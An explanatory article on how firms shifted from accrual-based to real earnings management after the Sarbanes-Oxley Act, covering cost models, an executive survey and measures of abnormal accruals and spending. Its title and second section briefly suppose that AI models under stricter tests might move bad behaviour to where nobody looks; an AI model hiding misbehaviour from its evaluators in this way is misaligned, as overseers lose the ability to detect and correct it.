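# The shift from accrual to real earnings management after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and what it suggests about checks on AI models

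## What are accrual and real earnings management, and what did the Sarbanes-Oxley Act change?

Earnings management is the use of accounting judgement or business decisions to change a company's reported profit, either to mislead people who rely on the figure or to reach a target. In accrual-based earnings management, managers change the estimates and methods in the accounts without changing how the business runs. In real earnings management, they alter the profit figure by changing the business itself, such as by cutting research, offering discounts or making more goods than they can sell.

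The distinction matters to regulators because a rule that restrains one method may not restrain the other. In 2002, after a run of accounting scandals, the United States tightened auditing and disclosure through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Cohen, Dey and Lys found that companies afterwards manipulated their estimates less and their operations more, in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, which they circulated as a working paper in 2007 and published in 2008. People who test AI models have a similar worry. They judge a model by the behaviour they can observe, so stricter tests might move bad behaviour to places where nobody is looking instead of removing it.

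### Profit, cash and accruals

A company's profit for the year is not the cash it took in minus the cash it paid out. If a firm delivers a machine in December and the customer pays in February, accountants count the sale in the first year although the cash arrives in the second. An accrual is the part of reported profit that is not cash received or paid in the period, so that

profit = cash flow from operations + accruals.

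Accruals can be negative, and many are estimates. Suppose customers owe a firm $200 million at the end of the year. Some will never pay, so the firm has to estimate the loss in advance. If management expects 5% of the debt to go unpaid, the firm records a $10 million expense, called a bad-debt provision, though no cash has moved. Lowering the estimate to 4% would reduce the expense to $8 million and raise profit by $2 million.

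Nobody knows the right percentage in December, so accounting standards leave the estimate to management, who know the customers best. This is sensible, because a profit figure without estimates would swing with the timing of payments. But it also gives discretion to the people whose performance the figure measures.

Those people usually have a particular target in mind, commonly zero (avoiding a loss), last year's profit or the forecast of stock-market analysts. Financial executives consider all three very important, according to a 2005 survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal that Roychowdhury (2006) discusses in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*. Cohen and colleagues report that 80% of participants in the same survey admitted they would cut spending on research, advertising and maintenance to meet a target, and 55.3% would delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice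 in value. It is surprising that so many admitted this, though they were describing what they would do rather than what they had done.

### Where judgement ends and fraud begins

Roychowdhury takes his general definition of earnings management from Healy and Wahlen (1999). They say managers manage earnings when they use judgement in financial reporting, or in structuring transactions, to mislead stakeholders about the company's performance or to influence contracts that depend on its accounting numbers. This definition is broad, and much of what it covers is legal.

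In the example of the $200 million of customer debts, suppose the firm's records support any estimate from 4% to 5%. A finance director who picks 4% because it gets her to the target has managed earnings but has probably broken no rule. If she writes 4% knowing that 6% will go unpaid, she has misstated the accounts. If the error is also large enough to matter to investors and she meant to deceive them, that is fraud. Her work is hard to check because the accounts show 4% in every case and don't record what she knew or why she chose that figure.

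Whether a decision counts as real earnings management also depends on motive, but no accounting rules govern the decision itself. Roychowdhury defines it as a departure from normal operating practice by managers who want at least some stakeholders to believe that the firm met its financial goals in the normal course of business. A firm that drops a promising research project in November to reach the analysts' forecast is managing earnings, while one that drops a project because it has failed is not. The accounts are accurate in both cases, because the firm spent less on research and reported spending less. Unless managers lie about their reasons, there is no false statement on which to base a fraud case.

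The early enforcement record fits this. In a 1996 paper, Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney studied actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, over overstated earnings. Roychowdhury notes that the paper lists no action that began with a decision about pricing, production or discretionary spending. About 40% of the actions concerned how firms recorded revenue. Roychowdhury could not tell whether any of these began with channel stuffing, a borderline case in which a firm pushes more goods onto its distributors than they can sell.

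### A $2 million shortfall

Suppose a firm expects a profit of $48 million against a target of $50 million. It could lower its bad-debt provision, cut research or overproduce. Ignoring tax, any of these can raise reported profit to $50 million, but they have very different effects on cash and on the following year.

| Method | This year's profit | This year's cash | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Lower the bad-debt provision by $2 million | Up $2 million | No change | Profit down $2 million if customers default as first expected; no effect on cash |
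| (b) Cut research by $2 million | Up $2 million | Up $2 million | Profit and cash down $2 million if the firm catches up on the work; otherwise an unknown loss of future income |
| (c) Make 1,111,111 units and sell 1,000,000 | Up $2 million | Down by the materials, labour and storage for 111,111 unsold units | Profit down $2 million if the firm runs the stock down; cash recovers in part |

Method (a) is the change from 5% to 4% described above. It doesn't affect what customers pay or how the business runs. If 5% of the debt goes bad after all, the firm has to record the missing $2 million as an expense next year, so the change has moved $2 million of profit from next year to this year.

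Method (b) works because accounting rules generally treat research spending as an expense in the year it is spent, so cutting it immediately raises both profit and cash. This gain does not reverse automatically. The firm may do the research a year late and bear the cost then, or it may never do it and lose whatever the project would have earned, which could be anything from nothing to many times $2 million.

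Method (c) is unusual because the firm raises its profit by spending more. Its factory has fixed overhead of $20 million a year, for things like rent and salaried supervisors, that does not change with output. Accountants spread this overhead across the units made and charge it against profit only when the units sell. If the firm makes 1,000,000 units and sells them all, the overhead is $20 per unit, and the full $20 million counts against this year's profit. If it makes 1,111,111 units and still sells 1,000,000, the overhead falls to $18 per unit. Only $18 million is then charged against profit, and the other $2 million (111,111 unsold units at $18) stays on the balance sheet as inventory, so profit is $2 million higher on the same sales.

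Cash goes the other way. The firm still pays the whole $20 million of overhead, and it also pays for materials and labour in 111,111 units that nobody has bought. At $10 a unit, say, that is another $1.1 million, before storage. (Storage is an expense too, so a real firm would have to build slightly more than this to land on $50 million.)

Suppose that the next year the firm again sells 1,000,000 units but makes only 888,889 and takes the rest from stock. It charges that year's $20 million of overhead plus the $2 million held over in inventory, so profit is $2 million lower than it would otherwise have been, though the firm spends $1.1 million less on materials and labour. If it keeps the excess stock instead, it postpones the $2 million charge. If the stock becomes unsaleable, the firm has to write off the full $3.1 million.

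Discounts are another common method. If a December promotion still leaves $20 of profit on each unit, and regular buyers keep paying the full price, the firm needs 100,000 additional sales to make the $2 million of profit it needs. Some of those sales would otherwise have happened in January. Roychowdhury points out that customers may also come to expect the lower price, which reduces margins on later sales too. Easier credit works in much the same way, since a car maker that offers interest-free loans at the end of its financial year is in effect cutting its prices.

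### Enron, WorldCom and the law that followed

The scandals behind the Sarbanes-Oxley Act were mostly about accounting. Enron, an energy trader in Houston, recorded expected profits on long-term contracts years before the cash would arrive, and hid debts and losses in partnerships, some of which its own finance chief ran. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. WorldCom, a telephone company, used a much cruder method. It recorded billions of dollars in fees for the use of other carriers' lines as assets, when they were ordinary running costs that should have reduced its profit. Overproduction also puts costs on the balance sheet, but it produces actual goods, and WorldCom had none to match these entries. The company admitted to $3.8 billion of them in June 2002 and went bankrupt in July. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited both companies and also sold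 consulting services to Enron.

President George W. Bush signed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* on 30 July 2002, nine days after WorldCom filed for bankruptcy. Some have described it as the most far-reaching securities law since the Securities Act of 1933, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability*. Most of the act concerns who checks companies' accounts and who is responsible for them.

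Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the accounting profession largely regulated itself. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the SEC, to oversee auditors. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and disciplines them. Under the act's original text, it could fine a firm up to $2 million for a violation, or up to $15 million if the conduct was intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent, and it could bar the firm from auditing listed companies.

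Section 201 dealt with the conflict of interest at Andersen. An auditor may no longer sell an audit client bookkeeping, valuations, the design of financial information systems or several other services, though it may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts) approves in advance. Section 204 requires the auditor to tell that committee which alternative accounting treatments it has discussed with management and which it preferred. This duty bears directly on accruals, because a finance director who talks her auditor into 4% must now expect independent directors to hear that the auditor would have preferred 5%.

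The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made it much harder for chief executives to deny responsibility for their company's accounts. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that, as far as they know, each annual and quarterly report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and fairly presents the company's finances. They must also tell the auditors and the audit committee about any fraud, however small, that involves management. Section 906 adds a certification backed by criminal penalties, and an officer who wilfully signs a false one faces up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

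Under Section 304, if misconduct leads a company to restate its accounts, its chief executive and chief financial officer must give back any bonus or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the company first published the faulty figures. They must also give back any profits they made from selling the company's shares in that time.

Internal controls are procedures meant to keep errors and improper entries out of the accounts, such as a rule that two people must approve any change to the default rate. Under section 404, management must assess these controls every year, and the outside auditor must give its own opinion on the assessment. The U.S. Code now exempts many newly listed companies and smaller filers from the auditor's part. Section 404 especially makes crude manipulation of the WorldCom kind harder, in which someone at headquarters orders an entry with no supporting paperwork.

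In late 2026, these provisions are all still law. The PCAOB still operates, but its 2026 budget of $362.1 million is 9.4% smaller than the previous year's, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). The SEC has also proposed, in *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), to require the auditor's opinion on internal controls only from companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares. The SEC estimates that this would exempt about 81% of reporting companies. The law firm A&O Shearman expects final rules in early 2027, according to its *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026).

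### What the Act left alone

For a manager facing the $2 million shortfall, these rules add difficulty and risk almost entirely to method (a). The auditor, who knows that PCAOB inspectors may reopen the file, wants evidence for the 4%. A second person has to approve the change. Two executives certify the result, and if it later proves to be a deliberate misstatement, they may lose their bonuses or go to prison. A low but defensible estimate is still legal, but the manager can defend a narrower range of estimates, and a bad guess is more dangerous to her personally.

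A manager who cuts research passes the same checks. The accounts accurately show that spending fell, so the controls have worked and both officers can sign in good conscience. Section 304 does not apply either, because it depends on a restatement, and a company has nothing to restate when its figures were right. Overproduction is slightly more open to challenge, since an auditor can ask whether the firm will ever sell the stock for what it cost, but if the goods exist and have a market, making too many of them is a business decision. So is offering a December discount on a genuine sale. The Act does not forbid a company to cut its research budget, lower its prices or keep the factory running, and it is hard to see how Congress could have forbidden these things without putting regulators in charge of ordinary management.

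## Why would stricter accounting checks push managers towards real earnings management?

The usual explanation is that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made manipulating accruals riskier but did not do the same for real actions, so a manager with a profit shortfall cuts research instead. This explanation depends on what she gains from a higher profit. Under some ordinary assumptions, stricter checks leave real earnings management unchanged or even reduce it.

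### A simple cost model

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real company. A manager is an amount T short of her earnings target. She closes the gap with accruals a and real actions r, so that a + r = T, and the effort costs her

cost = (c_a a² + c_r r²)/2.

The coefficients c_a and c_r measure how much each method harms her. With accruals, the harm comes from arguing with the auditor and risking penalties if the estimate turns out badly. With real actions, it comes mostly from the future profit that the firm loses, to the extent that she cares about it. Because the amounts are squared, each additional dollar harms her more than the one before. For example, an auditor may accept a default rate of 4.9% without comment but dispute 4%, and most research departments have only a little spending that nobody would miss.

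At the cheapest mix, the last dollar costs the same by either method, so c_a a = c_r r. (If the last dollar of accruals cost more, she could save by swapping it for a dollar of real actions.) Together with a + r = T, this gives

a = T c_r/(c_a + c_r) and r = T c_a/(c_a + c_r).

Suppose T is 10, c_r is 4 and c_a is 1. The manager uses 8 of accruals and 2 of real actions, at a total cost of 40. Stricter audits then raise c_a to 3. Keeping the same mix would raise her cost to 104, so she switches to 5.7 of accruals and 4.3 of real actions, which costs 85.7. Her real actions have more than doubled, although c_r has not changed. She still reports the target profit, but someone who looked only at her accruals would think she had cut her earnings management by more than a quarter.

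In the model, the manager chooses both amounts at once. In practice, she has to cut research before the year ends but can adjust accounting estimates for some weeks afterwards. Amy Zang later used this timing to test the trade-off.

### Two cases without a shift

The example assumes that the manager reaches her target whatever the cost. Suppose instead that reaching it is worth 60 to her and that a near miss is worth nothing. When c_a is 1, reaching the target costs her 40, for a net gain of 20. When c_a is 3, even the lowest-cost mix costs 85.7, so she gives up and reports the shortfall. Accruals fall from 8 to zero and real actions from 2 to zero. She drops the real actions too because they would close only a fifth of the gap, leaving her below the target.

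Tightening the checks raises the manager's real actions from 2 to 3 until c_a reaches about 1.7. Beyond that point she gives up, and her real actions drop to zero. A mild reform could therefore increase real earnings management at the same firm where a severe one would end it.

The effect of the reform also depends on the size of the gap. If the target is worth 60 to every manager, managers will close gaps up to about 12.2 when c_a is 1, but only up to about 8.4 when c_a is 3. After the reform, firms with gaps below 8.4 use more real actions than before, while firms with gaps between 8.4 and 12.2 stop using them. If gaps of every size are equally common, total real earnings management stays the same and total accrual-based earnings management falls by two thirds. If small gaps are more common than large ones, which seems likely, total real earnings management rises, but by less than the single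 firm's figures suggest.

The shift can also fail to happen when there is no target. Suppose the manager's bonus pays her a fixed gain g for every additional dollar of profit. She then uses each method until its last dollar costs her g, so a = g/c_a and r = g/c_r, and r does not depend on c_a. With g at 8, she starts with 8 of accruals and 2 of real actions, as before. When c_a rises to 3, her accruals fall to 2.7 and her real actions stay at 2. Her reported profit falls, but she has no target to reach, so another research cut is no more attractive than before.

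This result holds only if the two costs are separate. If a doubtful estimate also makes the auditor check the inventory more closely, a manager who drops the estimate can overproduce more easily, so r rises after all.

### Why more credible accounts can make real manipulation pay better

With a fixed gain per dollar, then, stricter checks on accruals don't affect real actions. But the accounting theorists Ralf Ewert and Alfred Wagenhofer showed why the gain might rise in their 2005 paper, *Economic Effects of Tightening Accounting Standards to Restrict Earnings Management*. In their model, the manager has no target to reach. She wants a high share price, which investors set after reading her reported profit. Her gain from an additional dollar of profit depends on how strongly investors react to it, which depends on how much they trust the accounts.

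*Earnings Management, Conservatism, and Earnings Quality* (Ewert and Wagenhofer, 2011) describes the general set-up of models in which investors anticipate earnings management. Managers decide how much to manipulate based on how they expect investors to react, investors decide how to react based on how much manipulation they expect, and in equilibrium both expectations are correct. Investors therefore allow for the average amount of manipulation, but they can't remove all of it from the figures because they don't know exactly how much a particular manager would gain from a higher share price. Real manipulation also costs the firm cash, and tighter standards restrict only accruals.

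If regulators tighten the standards, managers manipulate accruals less. Reported profit becomes a better guide to how the firm is doing, so investors sensibly move the share price further for each dollar of it. That includes any dollar that came from cancelling a research project, because investors can't tell it from the others. Managers therefore gain more from real manipulation than before, at no greater cost, so they do more of it.

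A small addition to the cost model gives a sense of the sizes involved. (The numbers are again only an illustration, and the calculation ignores the effect of the lost cash on the share price.) Let β be the amount by which investors raise the value of the firm for each dollar of unexpected profit. Rational investors set

β = V/(V + N),

where V is the variance of the firm's true profit and N is the variance that unpredictable manipulation adds to the reported figure. If the two are equal, a dollar of unexpected profit raises the firm's value by 50 cents. Suppose that this reaction gives the manager a gain of 8 per dollar, so that she again starts with 8 of accruals and 2 of real actions.

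When c_a rises from 1 to 3, the noise falls and β rises to 70 cents. β would rise to 82 cents if managers ignored investors' stronger reaction, but they respond by manipulating more than they otherwise would, which brings back some of the noise. With β at 70 cents, the manager's gain per dollar is 11.2, up from 8. Her accruals fall to 3.7, and her real actions rise from 2 to 2.8 even though she has no target to meet. The increase in real actions is smaller than in the version with a fixed target.

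Ewert and Wagenhofer also found that tighter standards can increase the total cost of manipulation. In the illustration, the total cost falls slightly, from 40 to 36.6. But if the accounts were so noisy at the start that investors reacted by only 30 cents, with all other starting values the same, it would rise from 40 to 43.5. The amount of manipulation falls from 10 in both versions, to 6.5 in the first and 7.1 in the second. A reform can thus reduce manipulation but increase its total cost, because a larger share of the remaining manipulation is of the expensive kind.

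*Modeling the Effect of Tightening Accounting Standards on Earnings Management* (2010) reworks the Graz model without assuming a particular probability distribution and, according to its abstract, treats the effect of real manipulation on firm value more realistically. In this version, tighter standards still increase real earnings management, but they reduce the total amount of earnings management. The smaller total could still do more harm, depending on how much harm a dollar of cancelled research does compared with a dollar of optimistic provisions.

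The theory is difficult to apply to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act because the Act tightened enforcement and hardly changed accounting standards. If enforcement only makes accrual manipulation harder, the argument still holds. But its first step, that stricter rules make the accounts more credible, is less certain for enforcement. In *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Firm Value and Financial Reporting Quality*, Ewert and Wagenhofer add an enforcement agency and an auditor who strategically chooses how much effort to put in. They find that more enforcement can lower both reporting quality and firm value, typically when it becomes too strong, even if enforcement costs nothing.

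### The same shift through pay contracts

A similar result holds without share prices. In *Real versus accounting earnings management*, Krapp, Schultze and Weiler (2024) model a manager who cares only about his pay. He works for two years. In the first, he divides his effort between daily operations and an investment, such as a new product, that pays off only in the second. His bonus depends on each year's measured profit, and he cares less about next year's bonus than this year's, perhaps because he may have left by then.

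Discretion over accruals is useful here. If the rules let the manager record part of the investment's future benefit now, this year's bonus rewards him for investing. Tighter rules make early recording harder, so he records less and invests less. Krapp and colleagues treat such underinvestment as a typical form of real earnings management.

The effect can be small. Suppose that an investment returns one dollar per unit, that the manager's bonus is 60% of measured profit in both years, and that he values next year's bonus at half of this year's. The best level of investment for the firm is 1 unit. The paper's formula has him investing 0.33 units when accruals are easiest to manipulate and 0.30 when they are impossible to manipulate. The tight rules therefore remove about a tenth of his investment, and his impatience and limited share of the profit explain the rest of the shortfall. This calculation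 holds the bonus rates fixed, whereas in the full model the firm's owner adjusts them. Nobody in the model needs to mislead investors or reach a target, so some of what Krapp and colleagues call real earnings management is just underinvestment.

### What finance executives said in 2003

These models all rest on the assumption that managers see cutting research and adjusting estimates as alternative ways to manage earnings. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked managers about this in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, the source of the 80% and 55.3% that Cohen and colleagues quote. They emailed the survey to 3,174 members of an organisation of financial executives and left paper copies on the chairs at a New York conference in November 2003. About one in ten of the people they approached replied, giving a sample of 401 companies.

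In one question, executives said which of nine actions, all within the accounting rules, their company might take if, near the end of the quarter, it looked likely to miss its earnings target. The percentages below come from the roughly 300 listed companies whose executives answered.

| Action | Type | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance | Real | 79.9% | 11.2% |
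| Delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value | Real | 55.3% | 23.5% |
| Record revenue now if either quarter is justifiable | Accounting | 40.4% | 38.1% |
| Give customers incentives to buy more this quarter | Real | 39.1% | 40.8% |
| Draw down reserves from earlier periods | Accounting | 27.9% | 50.5% |
| Postpone an accounting charge | Accounting | 21.3% | 62.7% |
| Sell investments or assets to record a gain | Real | 20.2% | 61.3% |
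| Buy back shares | Real | 12.4% | 68.5% |
| Alter accounting assumptions, such as allowances or pensions | Accounting | 7.9% | 78.2% |

Executives were ten times as likely to say they might cut spending as to say they might alter accounting assumptions, the action closest to the bad-debt example. This compares the most popular real action with the least popular accounting one. The order is mixed in the middle of the table, where booking revenue early, an accounting action, ranks slightly above offering customers incentives, a real one. Across all nine actions, executives still rated real actions higher on average than accounting ones, by far more than chance would explain.

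The 79.9% is also weaker evidence than it looks. A company with disappointing profits may have good reason to spend less on advertising, and the executives were not asked whether the cut would do any harm. The 55.3% is better evidence, because the executives agreed to a delay that they had been told would sacrifice value.

Another question asked the executives to imagine a project that would return 16% when their capital cost 12%, but would reduce this quarter's earnings per share by 10 cents. Analysts expected $1.90. If the company could take the project and still report $1.90, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. If the project would bring earnings down from $1.90 to $1.80, the average fell to 59%. The project and the 10-cent reduction were the same in both cases, so the drop of 21 percentage points is presumably due to the target.

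Suppose the company was going to miss its target by a long way in any case, with earnings of $1.40 without the project and $1.30 with it. A manager who cares only about the target should go ahead, since she will miss it either way. Yet the average chance of taking the project was just 52%, which surprised Graham and colleagues. Only 12% of respondents were more willing to take it at $1.40 than at $1.80. The executives seem to want every additional cent and also to care especially about the target. They therefore fall somewhere between the manager who gives up when the target is too hard to reach and the one who earns a fixed gain per dollar. The result also suggests that checks would have to be very severe before many of them gave up both methods.

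Graham and colleagues also interviewed 20 executives, and some of their remarks fit the cost model closely. One chief financial officer said that auditors can second-guess a firm's accounting policies but cannot readily challenge real actions taken in the ordinary course of business. Another feared that an overzealous regulator might later decide that even an appropriate accounting choice had been an attempt to manage earnings. A third preferred real actions but found them harder, because he had to understand the firm's operations from top to bottom. He called the accounting route "laziness on the part of the CFO".

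*Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006), a follow-up with two more interviews, describes a prominent firm that had four very valuable long-term projects and enough capital for all of them. The firm went ahead with only two because its chief financial officer was worried about missing the next few quarters' targets. This is stronger evidence than the percentages because the executive was describing something his firm had done.

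### How far to trust the answers

Almost everything else in the survey is hypothetical. Graham and colleagues asked what a company "might" do, which is easy to agree to, and they warn that their results represent beliefs rather than actions.

Stigma is a more serious problem. The conference took place 16 months after WorldCom's bankruptcy, when admitting that a company might alter its pension assumptions sounded more suspect than saying it might cut advertising. Respondents could remain anonymous, which helps, and the 129 who named their company answered much like the rest. Graham and colleagues argue that executives who openly admit to sacrificing value can't be holding back very much, and that the true figures for real actions may be even higher. This is a reasonable defence of the 79.9% and the 55.3%, but a much weaker one of the 7.9%, because an executive can be candid about research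 budgets and still be guarded about accruals.

Even if every answer was honest, the survey could not show that managers had changed their methods since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Graham and colleagues ran it once, in late 2003, and had no answers to the same question from 2001. The 7.9% of executives willing to alter accounting assumptions would be strong evidence of a shift if the figure had been 30% in 2001, but there would have been no shift if it had been about 8% then too. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the scandals and the new certification rules may have changed what managers prefer, or only what they will admit to.

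A 1990 survey by Bruns and Merchant suggests that at least part of managers' preference for real earnings management is older than the Act. Managers in the survey already considered it more ethical to manage earnings through operating decisions than through accounting procedures.

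## How do researchers measure manipulation they cannot observe?

Nobody has a full list of the companies that manipulated their earnings. The closest substitute is the SEC's enforcement record, but it is a skewed sample. Dechow (2011) points out that the SEC may be more likely to pursue cases in which the share price fell quickly after the manipulation was revealed, because investors' losses are then easier to identify. The record is almost useless for studying real earnings management, since cutting a research budget breaks no rule. Researchers therefore estimate what a firm's figures would normally have been, subtract that estimate from the reported figures, and treat the difference as a sign of manipulation.

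Researchers estimate a firm's normal accruals or spending from those of similar firms. For example, they might take every listed chemical company in 1998 and run a regression, which finds the formula that best predicts each company's accruals or spending from factors such as its size and sales. They fit a separate formula for each industry and year, and divide all amounts by the firm's total assets at the start of the year to compare large firms with small ones. The gap between a firm's actual figure and the prediction is its residual. Manipulation is only one part of the residual, which includes everything the formula leaves out. Most arguments about these measures concern how large the other parts are.

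### The modified Jones model

The usual model for accruals comes from a 1991 paper by Jones, which Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney modified in 1995:

normal accruals/A = α₁(1/A) + α₂(ΔREV − ΔREC)/A + α₃(PPE/A).

A is total assets at the start of the year, ΔREV is the change in revenue, ΔREC is the change in receivables (the money customers owe), and PPE is property, plant and equipment. A firm's discretionary accruals are its actual accruals minus its predicted accruals.

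The PPE term accounts for depreciation, the yearly expense for wear on buildings and machines. Depreciation lowers profit without using cash, so it is a negative accrual. In Roychowdhury's American sample, the average α₃ in the original Jones model is −0.06, so $100 million of property normally goes with accruals of about −$6 million. The revenue term accounts for growth. A growing firm has more customers who haven't paid yet, which raises its accruals, but it also owes its suppliers more, which lowers them. The coefficient can therefore be positive or negative. It averages 0.049 in Roychowdhury's sample and −0.010 in the British sample of *Detecting Earnings Management*, a comparison of accrual and real models. The 1/A term accounts for a dollar amount of accruals that does not grow with the firm.

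The modified Jones model subtracts the change in receivables (ΔREC) from the change in revenue. Suppose a firm invents $10 million of credit sales, which raises its accruals, revenue and receivables by $10 million each. With a coefficient of 0.049 on the change in revenue, the original Jones model would treat about $0.5 million of the accruals as normal and only $9.5 million as discretionary. The modified model treats the full $10 million as discretionary, but it does the same when the credit sales are genuine. Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh argue that models of this type produce many false positives among fast-growing firms, whose accruals rise for good commercial reasons.

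Studies often average the absolute values of discretionary accruals because manipulation can raise or lower profit. Managers may push profit down in a good year to build a reserve for a bad one, and an accrual that inflates this year's profit usually lowers next year's. If one firm's discretionary accruals are 4% of its assets and another's are −4%, the signed average is zero even if both firms have manipulated their accounts, while the average absolute value is 4%. The signed average is also uninformative when the accruals are estimated by a regression with a constant, because the residuals for each industry and year then average exactly zero, whatever the managers did.

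Absolute values also rise whenever accruals become harder to predict, even at honest firms. In a recession, firms write off stock and wait longer for customers to pay, some much more than others. If the average absolute value falls from 4% to 3% after the recession, the cause may be more honest managers or just calmer business conditions.

### Roychowdhury's three models

Roychowdhury applied the same method to cash flow from operations, production costs and discretionary expenses. His formulas, which follow a 1998 model by Dechow, Kothari and Watts, predict all three from sales:

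normal cash flow/A = a₀ + a₁(1/A) + b₁(S/A) + b₂(ΔS/A)

normal production costs/A = a₀ + a₁(1/A) + b₁(S/A) + b₂(ΔS/A) + b₃(ΔS₋₁/A)

normal discretionary expenses/A = a₀ + a₁(1/A) + b(S₋₁/A).

S is this year's sales, ΔS is the change since last year, and S₋₁ and ΔS₋₁ are the same quantities a year earlier. Each formula has its own coefficients.

Production costs are the cost of goods sold plus the change in inventory. In the earlier example of overproduction, the cost of goods sold fell from $30 million to $28 million while inventory rose by $3.1 million, so production costs rose from $30 million to $31.1 million. The extra $1.1 million is what the firm spent on materials and labour for the unsold units. Delaying the write-off of obsolete stock, a form of accrual manipulation, does not change production costs, because it lowers the cost of goods sold but leaves inventory higher by the same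 amount.

Discretionary expenses are research, advertising, and selling, general and administrative costs, the last of which include training, maintenance and travel. Roychowdhury predicts these expenses from last year's sales because managers can inflate this year's. If he used this year's sales, a December promotion would raise predicted spending, and the firm would appear to have cut its budgets even if it hadn't.

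To see the models at work, take an invented firm with $500 million of assets at the start of the year. It has sales of $600 million this year, $550 million last year and $540 million the year before. Roychowdhury's average coefficients give normal production costs of

−0.1715 − 0.6969/500 + 0.7874 × 1.2 + 0.0404 × 0.1 − 0.0147 × 0.02 = 0.7757,

or 77.57% of assets, which is $387.9 million. (A real study would use the coefficients for the firm's own industry and year.) The other two predictions work the same way.

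| Measure | Normal | Actual | Abnormal | Abnormal, % of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production costs | $387.9m | $400m | +$12.1m | +2.4% |
| Discretionary expenses | $166.7m | $155m | −$11.7m | −2.3% |
| Cash flow from operations | $46.1m | $45m | −$1.1m | −0.2% |

The firm's production costs are high and its discretionary expenses are low, as they would be if managers were manipulating operations to raise profit. Its cash flow is almost normal, but managers could still be doing so. Overproduction and discounts lower cash flow relative to sales, while cuts in discretionary spending raise it, so the effects may roughly cancel.

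| Method | Production costs | Discretionary expenses | Cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts or easier credit | High | No direct effect | Low |
| Overproduction | High | No direct effect | Low |
| Cutting research or advertising | No direct effect | Low | High |

Both low and high cash flow are therefore ambiguous evidence of manipulation. This complicates studies that combine the three measures into one score, such as Cohen, Dey and Lys's.

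All three formulas include a constant, so the residuals average zero in every industry and year. If every chemical company had cut its research spending by 1% of its assets in 2003, that year's formula would have predicted that much less spending, and the cut would not have made any company look abnormal. The measures can only show that some firms cut more than others.

### Firms that just avoided a loss

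Roychowdhury tested his measures on firms with a likely motive to manipulate earnings. His sample contained 21,758 firm-years (one firm in one year) from 4,252 American companies outside banking and regulated industries, covering 1987 to 2001. He classed 503 firm-years as suspect because their profit was at least zero but less than 0.5% of assets.

He chose this range because many more firms report a tiny profit than a tiny loss. The usual explanation is that some firms heading for a small loss manipulate their earnings to report a profit. *Does earnings management matter for strategy research?* uses the size of such pile-ups to estimate that about 15% of firm-years in a large American database involve manipulation to reach a profit. Other researchers have attributed at least part of the pile-up just above zero to taxes or the way studies scale profits. Neel, in *The Upside of Loss Aversion*,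 finds that managers' efforts to avoid losses also contribute to it. The suspect group therefore probably contains a higher share of manipulators than average, but also many firms that simply had a poor year.

Roychowdhury compared the suspect firms with the others after allowing for size, profit and the ratio of market value to book value. The suspect firms had lower cash flow (by 2.0% of assets), lower discretionary expenses (by 5.9%) and higher production costs (by 5.0%). All three differences were statistically significant. Research spending alone differed by only 0.8% of assets, and the evidence for that difference was weaker.

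Manipulation probably doesn't account for all of the 5.9%. The suspect firms reported profits of less than 0.5% of assets. If they had got there by cutting spending by 5.9% of assets, they would otherwise have had pre-tax losses of more than 5% of assets. A firm facing such a loss would need extraordinary cuts to report even a tiny profit.

Roychowdhury's later checks give smaller differences. The table gives them as percentages of assets.

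| Comparison | Cash flow | Discretionary expenses | Production costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect firms against all others | −2.0 | −5.9 | +5.0 |
| Suspect firms against firms with profits or losses within 7.5% of assets | −1.7 | −1.8 | +2.8 |
| Suspect firms, after matching on last year's profitability | −1.2 | −4.6 | +2.8 |
| Firms that beat analysts' forecasts by one cent, after matching on profitability | −0.7 | −1.7 | +0.8 |

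Roychowdhury matched each firm with the one in its industry closest in profitability and subtracted the match's abnormal figure from the firm's own. All the differences in the table remain significant, though the result for analysts' forecasts is barely significant if the target is the forecast at the end of the financial year instead of the last one before the firm announced its earnings.

The second row is probably the fairest test, because it leaves out firms with very large profits or losses. In that comparison, the suspect firms had higher abnormal production costs than any other group, which is good evidence for manipulation. The result for discretionary expenses is less clear, because two groups of firms that reported losses, including one with losses between 0.5% and 1% of assets, also had unusually low spending. They may have tried to avoid a loss and failed, or firms in difficulty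 may just spend less.

Roychowdhury also predicted where the effect should be strongest. Only manufacturers can overproduce, and the abnormal production costs of suspect manufacturers were higher than those of other suspect firms by 4.6% of assets. The signs of manipulation were also weaker at suspect firms with more institutional shareholders, such as pension funds. He argues that if the unusual costs were a sensible response to hard times, it would be hard to explain why sophisticated investors should reduce them. This is a fair point, but institutions also choose which firms to own, and they may avoid the kind of firm that has unusual costs.

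### When a strategy looks like manipulation

The most damaging criticism of Roychowdhury's models, which Srivastava made in a 2019 paper, is that they cannot separate manipulation from differences in how firms in the same industry compete. The models assume that all firms in an industry would have the same pattern of costs if none of them managed earnings, and that sales alone determine what a firm should spend. But a new drug company may spend heavily on research for products it will not sell for years, while an old one may rely on established brands. The regression averages the two, so the new company appears to overspend and the old one appears to cut its budgets.

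Srivastava tested this on 4,929 American firms in 2014, sorting them within each industry by how long they had been listed. Abnormal selling, general and administrative costs averaged −14.4% of assets in the oldest quarter and +20.4% in the youngest. When he drew random samples of 100 firms, large cuts in these costs appeared in 94% of the samples of old firms and 1% of the samples of young ones. Overproduction appeared in 6% of the samples in both groups. Production costs follow sales closely, so the formula is less prone to error there.

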